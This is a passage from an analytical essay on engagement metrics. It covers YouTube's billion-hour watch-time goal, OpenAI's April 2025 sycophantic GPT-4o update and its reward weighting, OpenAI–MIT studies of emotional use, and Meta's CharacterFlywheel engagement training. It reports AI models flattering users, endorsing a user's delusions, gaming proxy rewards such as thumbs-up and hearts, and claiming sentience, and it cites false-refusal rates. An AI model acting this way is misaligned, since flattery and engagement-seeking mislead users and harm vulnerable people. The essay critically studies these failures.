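Goodrow defended the billion-hour goal in February 2026 at the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, which YouTube lost and has appealed (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). He presented the metric as a measure of user value (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*) and told jurors that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value (The Star, 2026, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*). That claim about YouTube's design is hard to accept for 2012 to 2016, when the company ranked watch time above every other metric, but it may be true of the system since then.

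Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, also told jurors that Goodrow profited from engagement because his pay had risen with the share price. A bonus tied to hours watched would be stronger evidence, since Google's share price depends on much besides YouTube. Goodrow said his children watched for five or six hours a day and that it was "very good" for them, according to ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*.

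Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026) collects extracts from more internal documents from the related federal litigation, but the group campaigns against large technology companies and chose the most damaging sentences. The most informative extract is from a 2019 strategy paper, which says that getting people to use YouTube more often each day was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". The paper treats more frequent daily use as a goal, three years after YouTube reached a billion hours a day, and acknowledges that it conflicted with another goal.

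According to an estimate in a 2018 document, about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. Together they watched at least 64 million hours a day, more than 6% of the billion-hour goal. Total watch time would be the same if ten times as many people had each watched a tenth as much.

Other extracts prove less than Tech Oversight suggests. The line "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction" comes from one employee's 2012 email reviewing an app for creators. In 2021 a product manager wrote that helping people with late-night use had a lower return on investment than other projects. This was in the digital wellbeing team's own plan, and the return may have meant the benefit to users for a given amount of work, though Tech Oversight takes it to mean that protecting children's sleep wasn't profitable enough.

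Goodrow also testified that YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure, because a good recommendation system immediately finds what people want. That description fits someone looking for a particular video, such as a boxing match, better than a teenager scrolling through a feed. In a 2024 draft, managers of YouTube's products for young people worried about "prolonged unintentional use", especially of short videos, and partly blamed the "infinite feed experience".

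YouTube still reports hours to investors. In May 2025 its chief executive said that people watched more than a billion hours on televisions alone, according to a transcript from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025). A year later he cited 2 billion daily viewers and 200 million hours a day on American televisions (another Alphabet transcript).

### An improvement on views, and what it missed

Watch time was a better measure than views for the problem YouTube had in 2011. A misleading thumbnail can get people to click, but few of them will keep watching for twenty minutes, so switching to watch time removed much of the reward for deceiving viewers. Goodrow told Tandon that most of the misleading videos began to disappear.

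There is much less evidence that viewers became happier, because in the early years YouTube judged the change largely by watch time itself. The surveys were its first real check on viewers' happiness, and it introduced them because viewers regretted some of what they watched. Participants in Mozilla Foundation research described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want YouTube to recommend again.

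Watch time and star ratings don't measure whether a video is true. Goodrow concedes that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Critics inside and outside the company said that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Goodrow replies that YouTube has seen no evidence that conspiracy theories and similar "borderline" videos are more engaging on average, and that demoting tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. The tabloid result is good evidence that people can want less of something they click on. The point about average engagement is weaker, because recommendations are chosen for each person separately, and a video that bores most people can still keep the few who believe it watching for hours.

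In 2019 YouTube began demoting borderline videos, regardless of their effect on viewing or satisfaction, using a model trained on the judgements of human evaluators. People in the United States then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

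## ChatGPT: return rates and the sycophantic update of April 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it was a research laboratory with a hastily built demonstration, and its researchers weren't used to counting customers. Nick Turley, who had joined that summer to develop products and later ran ChatGPT, asked people why they loved it and got a different story from each of them. He was so confused that his first hire after the launch was a data scientist, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*

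In early 2023 OpenAI also hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT by the hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Until then researchers had judged their work by whether demonstrations such as the image generator DALL-E impressed people, and some asked, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?"

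Turley's team had a reasonable answer, since a demonstration can impress people who would never use the product twice. But usage shows only that people want something from a product, and Turley's own conversations had shown how hard it was to tell what. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, two of the *New York Times* reporters who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

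### How HH beat the other versions

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated the model's personality and helpfulness five times in a year and was preparing another update for April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers usually test many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones into a single model, and evaluate that model before launch.

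For the April update, OpenAI built many versions, each using a slightly different method to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. It first ran offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions that a model answers before any customer sees it. It then A/B tested a handful of versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety on a small number of users. Employees came to call the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

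OpenAI also relied on what it called a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's chat system to discuss HH's sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

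OpenAI's own account of the objection is milder. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that others said the model "felt" slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never reached the formal test reports. The difference still matters because it is easier to excuse managers for overruling a vague unease than for overruling colleagues who had correctly identified the problem.

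Managers had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test scores and happy users because a few experts disliked it. They released it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". In the recipe app's case, a survey could have shown that fewer people were finding dinner, but OpenAI had no equivalent number. Its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The Model Behavior team therefore had only its judgement to weigh against figures for user preference and return rates.

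The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon posted examples of absurd flattery. When one person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Other examples were more serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

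By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that all free users had the old version back, Fortune reported.

The system prompt may have caused some of the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said was the original prompt, which instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". An OpenAI model designer also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But OpenAI still rolled back the whole update after rewriting the prompt, so it evidently thought the training had gone wrong too.

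### How thumbs-up clicks weakened the restraint

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal, much as Facebook chose how many likes a comment was worth.

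For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can either criticise it honestly or praise it. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Half of users would give the honest answer a thumbs-up, and 90% would give one to the flattery. If *w* is the weight on thumbs, then

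Reward = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × chance of a thumbs-up

| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattery | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal always scores honesty higher, but once *w* passes one third, the training as a whole favours flattery. A team that tried a weight of 0.2 would see no harm, and neither would a second team that separately made a change with the same effect, but the two changes together would make the training favour flattery. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly said that its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone, but that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

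Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people click within seconds, long before someone with a bad business plan finds out that it is bad. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

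That remedy depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. Whether a user comes back the next day is a longer-term measure than whether they rate a response now, and HH won on that too. If OpenAI had ignored the thumbs ratings and picked the version with the best return rate, it would still have picked HH.

OpenAI did not mention training on return rates in either of its explanations. It put thumbs-up clicks into the reward, so training optimised for them automatically, while people used return rates to choose between finished versions. Choosing among a handful of versions optimises a measure much less strongly than training does, but in April both methods favoured the same model.

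The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had relied on user feedback more broadly, and that this considerably increased GPT-4o's daily active users (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". A blog post of the same title by ziyunli quotes more of the article. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and employees called training on these choices "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way were hardly any better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

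Usage therefore rose without much improvement in what those tests measured. The answers may still have become better in other ways, since a science test doesn't measure how clear an explanation is or how kind its tone is. Preference data can't separate these improvements from flattery, because users choose answers for both reasons.

### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version from late March that employees called GG, which was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

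HH reached all users for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the harm people now associate with sycophancy. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the problems occurred throughout the spring and summer of 2025, with some beginning in March. They describe people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day while it agreed with them, and one who came to believe he lived in a computer simulation.

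Fifty cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. Some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one that year anyway, and people who are already becoming delusional may turn to a chatbot because of their delusions. But the transcripts show the model encouraging false beliefs, which is a fault whether or not it caused the crisis.

### What the OpenAI and MIT studies measured

OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment before the April update. In 2024 it gave outside testers early access to a new voice mode, and some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. Its safety researchers then ran two studies with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of ordinary users and one of paid volunteers.

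In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as pet names or requests for emotional support. They also surveyed 4,076 users of the voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were among its heaviest users, and the rest were randomly sampled users who chose to answer. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Most of about 6,000 heavy users whose conversations were checked showed almost none of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only among the tenth who showed them most, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

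The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial that asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups of roughly 109. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

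The heaviest users had the worst results on all four measures. They ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This became the best-known finding of the two studies, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. People who had less contact with others at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well talk more to a chatbot and also become lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and each person's starting scores, but those adjustments can't account for events during the month.

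The link was also fairly weak. The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in a person's social contact was −0.217, so differences in time account for about 5% of the differences in that change. (Squaring a correlation gives this share.)

Loneliness fell a little on average over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either ChatGPT or the time of year might explain the decrease.

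Random assignment allows firmer conclusions about the product's design. People assigned the text version used it for 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Some of the gap between text and voice may be because speaking takes longer than reading. Still, the company can get people to spend more time with the chatbot by changing how it presents itself, without making its answers more useful.

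Fang and colleagues found that, among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage faded among those who used it for longer. An equal-time comparison is a poor guide to whether a company should release a voice mode. If voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer harms them, the comparison leaves out that harm.

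The trial also provides little evidence about the people in the *Times* investigation. Its participants averaged just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, while the people in the worst cases talked for hours.

### Rare harms and average results

Phang and colleagues warn that effects on a small group of heavy users may disappear in averages across the whole platform. OpenAI's later estimates show how small the group might be. After August 2025, its safety team examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, those percentages equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

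Suppose OpenAI tests a new model on 10,000 users. At these rates, about 7 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 15 would show strong attachment. If the new model made possible signs of psychosis or mania 50% more common, three or four more people would show them. That increase is well within chance variation, so an A/B test wouldn't reveal it even if someone were looking for it. If those people came back every day, they would also slightly improve the new model's return rate.

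### Time spent and daily users

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about "time spent or clicks", and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. In the same post, it said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

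In one respect, a return rate is a better measure than time spent. Someone who gets an answer in two minutes and someone who talks until 3 a.m. each count as one daily user, so a company that wants more daily users has no direct reason to prolong a session. YouTube had one when it set out to reach a billion hours of viewing a day. But dependence can also raise the return rate, because someone who talks until 3 a.m. because ChatGPT is their only friend will probably come back the next day.

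In October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo with several goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

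This goal makes daily use a target, with a level and a date. It is consistent with the August post, in which OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success but endorsed return visits. OpenAI has published no such target for how many people finish what they came to do, although it said in August that it cared more about this. The memo's other goals may have covered it, and 5% isn't an extreme target. By February 2026 ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to an internal message described by Business Today (2026).

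OpenAI also had a target for weekly users. It had hoped to reach 1 billion by the end of 2025 but was only just approaching that number in July 2026, The Information reported. By December 2026 it was claiming 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, a problem news sites have long had in counting unique visitors.

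OpenAI came under pressure to grow when smarter models were no longer bringing surges in usage as reliably as they had in earlier years. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, reports that some employees noticed this change during 2025. If most people's questions are already easy for the model, they may not notice that it has become better at physics, but they will notice if it becomes friendlier. A team with a target for daily users therefore has more reason to work on personality.

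On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT and postponing projects such as advertising and AI agents (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). Schechner and colleagues report that he asked in his memo for "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought OpenAI had by then dealt with the worst effects and could grow without them.

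### The argument over healthy engagement

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Like Netflix's engineers, it argues that people keep paying for a product only if it really helps them. OpenAI can also point out that it withdrew HH within days and, in August 2025, replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusions more. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, so OpenAI had made its product less appealing to them for the sake of safety.

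OpenAI also promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to stop a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. If it keeps this promise, sycophancy has become a guardrail metric. Outsiders have trouble checking, because the company publishes summaries of its fixes without technical details and hasn't arranged independent verification, as Georgetown Law's technologists complained in July 2025.

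Critics reply that OpenAI knew the danger. In 2020 its staff studied Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends, and saw how distressed some users became when the app changed. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

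The Decoder reported a more general criticism at the time of the rollback, that any company selling a chatbot to consumers will put engagement first, as social networks did, so withdrawing one update changes little. GPT-5 is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since a company that always put engagement first wouldn't have released a model that people found cold. But the October and December memos followed within four months of its release. In October Altman also said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and announced that adults could have a friendlier chatbot again, with erotic conversations to follow.

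Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to unhappy or grateful users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o completely on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the true number may be several times higher. One of them, a 42-year-old man in Arizona, said that the model had talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents, according to OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. He may be right, but a return rate counts him the same way as the man who thought he lived in a simulation. Judging whether use is "healthy" therefore requires another measure, and OpenAI hasn't said on the basis of which measure it would accept fewer daily users.

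### Sycophancy in later models

Tests in late 2025 found that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. The MIT group also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

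The Stanford team found one important weakness in GPT-5, which couldn't recognise a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The weakness matters because the worst cases of 2025 developed over weeks, while many tests of sycophancy use a single question and answer.

These results apply to a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and reports on its successors conflict. In early 2026 admirers of GPT-4o complained that GPT-5.2 had too many guardrails and discouraged the kind of relationship they wanted, which suggests that it was less likely to go along with users. In September 2026 other users said that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter tried five ways of getting it to flatter and agree, and came to a different conclusion. Five attempts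 by one person are weak evidence, and so are complaints, since the people who post them are rarely typical.

Flattery may also have become harder to notice. HH praised the idea of a soggy cereal café, and users noticed the flattery within a weekend. Georgetown Law's technologists report that AI experts have warned that later models may flatter more skilfully. A model that criticises two minor points in a business plan and then endorses it would seem honest to the plan's owner, who would probably give the response a thumbs-up and come back the next day.

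## Meta's AI characters: engagement as a training objective

OpenAI used engagement to choose between versions of GPT-4o, but said it wanted ChatGPT to be useful. A team at Meta made engagement the stated goal of training. Its model plays the AI characters that people create in Meta's AI Studio by giving each one a name, a personality and some instructions. People can share these characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web.

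Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper named after their training process, "We define our goal as improving user engagement breadth and depth." They describe 15 versions of the model, released between March 2024 and March 2025. The first seven were mainly for internal testing. Meta opened the characters to the public on 29 July 2024 and released the other eight versions to real users.

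Developers can train an assistant in mathematics or programming by checking its answers against correct ones. A question like "how was your day?" has no correct answer, so the team needed another way to tell a good reply from a bad one.

### One turn of the flywheel

Training needs a score that a computer can calculate immediately for any reply, but the team can measure how engaging a model is only by giving it to real people for a week. Nie and colleagues therefore train other models to predict what people will find engaging. They compare the process to climbing an unmapped mountain by repeatedly sampling the nearby ground, sketching its contours and taking a step uphill.

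Each step begins with conversations from the current version. The team removes those that fail its privacy and safety checks and thins out near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter.

Annotators then compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. From their choices the team trains its main reward model, which gives every reply a score. If *d* is reply A's score minus reply B's, the model's estimate of the chance that an annotator prefers A is

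*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Smaller reward models instead learn from users' behaviour to predict things like whether a reply will get a thumbs-up.

To produce training examples, the team has a model write several replies to each of many real messages and keeps the highest-scoring reply if it clears a threshold. The team then trains Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, to imitate these replies, along with examples that cover safety, image generation and general skills. After a small round of fixes for safety and style, the team applies reinforcement learning, using excerpts from real conversations as prompts. The reward model scores one reply at a time, without accounting for how the rest of the conversation will go.

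After checking the new version offline, the team runs an A/B test for seven days, usually with about 10% of users on the new version and another 10% on the old one. If the new version does well, it replaces the old one, and the team uses its conversations to start the next cycle. Training on excerpts from the latest version's chats instead of older chats raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

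As OpenAI did in April 2025, Meta's team thus lets training raise one measure automatically and uses another to decide what to release.

### Breadth, depth and lift

Suppose that *n* people take part in one arm of a test. Let *y*ᵢ be the share of days on which person *i* used the product, and *s*ᵢ that person's total engagement over the week, which an appendix suggests is the number of messages they sent. Then

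Breadth = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ)/*n*

Depth = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/(number of people with *s*ᵢ above zero)

Lift = 100 × (new version's result/old version's result − 1)

Breadth, the average number of daily active users divided by the size of the group, is a familiar metric under a new name. Depth resembles time spent, but it seems to count messages instead of minutes.

Here are five invented people who use the old version for a week and five similar people who use the new one:

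| | Old: days | Old: messages | New: days | New: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 7 | 84 | 7 | 114 |
| Regular user | 4 | 24 | 5 | 20 |
| Occasional user | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| One-off user | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Absent user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** | **120** | **15** | **144** |

The five people in each group had 35 possible person-days of use, so breadth rises from 14/35 (0.40) to 15/35 (0.43), a lift of 7.1%. Four people in each group sent something, so depth rises from 30 messages to 36, a lift of 20%. The heavy user accounts for the whole increase in messages, while the regular and occasional users write less than their counterparts.

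Depth can also rise because someone leaves. If the new version's one-off user had never written, breadth would be back at 0.40, but depth would be 140/3, or 46.7 messages, a 56% increase. Looking at both measures guards against mistaking this rise for an improvement, but it doesn't help with the heavy user, who counts as a success on both.

### Which user signals the team kept

The team tried five signals from users' behaviour: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. For most of these, it trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to produce the signal.

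Meta eventually kept only the predictions of whether a user would send another message and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used these as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the fine-tuning examples, but decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model could exploit their flaws. Users often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to give long answers instead of asking. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, which Nie and colleagues say reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get positive reactions at a different rate from others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply.

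Another Meta team did use a reaction as a direct reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked on the company's general assistant, Meta AI, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the one for safety 0.3. The team then tried three weights for hearts in a live A/B test:

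| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The model became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People give hearts when a conversation ends well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes kept saying it to people who hadn't finished.

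The model was cutting conversations short, which is the opposite of what critics of engagement usually fear. Heart reactions had been chosen for their link to retention, but they were such a loose proxy that optimising hard for them could reduce it. The failure was also easy to spot, because anyone who reads a few transcripts will notice a chatbot that says "bye" four times. A model that had learned to make people a little more attached to it would be much harder to catch by reading transcripts.

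The main training reward for the characters came from annotators' opinions of which reply was more engaging. These opinions are better than raw user behaviour, such as clicks, in one respect, because annotators can follow guidelines. But under the guidelines as described, annotators weren't asked which reply would be better for the person receiving it.

### Eight public versions

The table gives the A/B results for each public version. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, where 50% means no difference. One column is for real users' conversations, and the other is for conversations with staff and contractors.

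| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Reward model, users | Reward model, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

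Six of the eight versions improved on both measures, according to Nie and colleagues' figures. They report seven, but version 8's breadth fell slightly. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 gained on both by more than chance could easily explain. The best results, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, were much larger than the steps of about 0.2% by which YouTube reached its billion hours.

If the team tested each version against the one before, and if the gains lasted, they compound to 21% more breadth and 74% more depth in about seven months. Those figures are probably too high, because a week is too short for people to tire of a change they enjoy at first, and part of version 13's gain may only have recovered what version 12 lost. Nie and colleagues also show total engagement rising over the period, but caution that model updates don't explain all of the rise.

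Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than conversation. Version 9 let users ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9 gained in total. In version 10, characters began to send unrequested pictures whenever the model predicted that one would enrich the chat. The team calls this the main reason for version 10's gain.

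### Version 12

Version 12 had the highest reward-model result on users' conversations, 70.7%. But depth fell by 2.9%, which was barely statistically significant, and breadth hardly changed. On internal conversations, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues call this overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited sample of conversations and is reliable only for replies similar to those in the sample. The harder reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores, the more replies it finds that the reward model overrates, as Goodhart's law predicts.

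The reward models were often wrong. The most recent one whose accuracy the team published agreed with annotators 75% of the time on finished conversations and 65% on live ones, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier reward models did barely better than guessing on live conversations collected after their training. What language models write to be engaging may also differ from what engages people. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026) found that several models added explicit reasoning when asked to write more engaging answers, while upvotes on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu went more to emotion and memorable phrasing.

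Afterwards the Meta team decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They would treat a higher figure as a warning that training had gone too far. This limit on the proxy is unusual because engineers are supposed to stop when the score gets too high.

Eight versions are weak evidence for setting the limit at 65%. Version 11 had already exceeded that level and did very well. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the new limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the best breadth result. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the 27-point gap between its two reward-model results, since the next largest gap was 11 points. The team also treats such a gap as a warning, and on these figures it looks more useful than the 65% limit.

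The team could recognise version 12 as a failure because it could check the reward model's predictions against real engagement, but it had no better measure to check engagement itself against. If a version had raised breadth and depth by making lonely people dependent on it, that would have counted as a success in the A/B test, and the next version would have learned from its conversations.

### Safety, steerability and welfare

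Steerability is how well a character keeps to the personality and instructions its creator wrote. Testers mildly provoked the characters, and a language model judged whether the replies broke the instructions. The share of replies that broke them fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Scores on a standard test of instruction-following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. Nearly all of this improvement came before the public launch, so it can't show what happened to steerability once the team was optimising for engagement among the public.

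Steerability is also different from safety. If someone creates a possessive boyfriend, the model scores well by being possessive.

For safety, Nie and colleagues say they use automatic classifiers to check new characters, users' messages and the model's replies. People review a character when the classifiers' results are uncertain or when users report it. Every version has to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. These precautions are sensible, but the team doesn't publish how often harmful replies got through. The closest figure it gives measures excessive caution. The rate of false refusals, where a character turns down a harmless request, fell from 19.6% to 14.6% on internal conversations.

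Nie and colleagues report no measure of users' welfare. They tracked whether replies were positive, preachy or repetitive, which are properties of the text, but didn't report asking users whether they were glad they had spent the time or felt more or less lonely afterwards. Yet the paper describes the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", and cites research both on companions that reduce loneliness and on companions that do harm.

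Depth in particular seems to need such a check. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as otherwise. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. Romantic messages may not be what prolongs the conversation, since people who are already attached may both write more and talk of love. But whatever the cause, a team that selects for longer conversations may also select for such messages.

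Users' welfare can be measured, though slowly and imperfectly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, with 439 people answering the second time. Heavier users at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship later. Sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. As in OpenAI and MIT's trial, some of the causation may run the other way, from low well-being to chatbot use.

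The developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, train it on return visits but can also check whether users' symptoms improve. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), the training uses the predicted chance that a user will come back, on the grounds that nobody benefits from a treatment they have abandoned. The developers also report that people who use Ash more improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. This is only an association, since people who are getting better may be more willing to carry on. But if use and symptoms ever rose together, the questionnaire would reveal the problem, while the breadth and depth metrics would look excellent.

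### The team's defence

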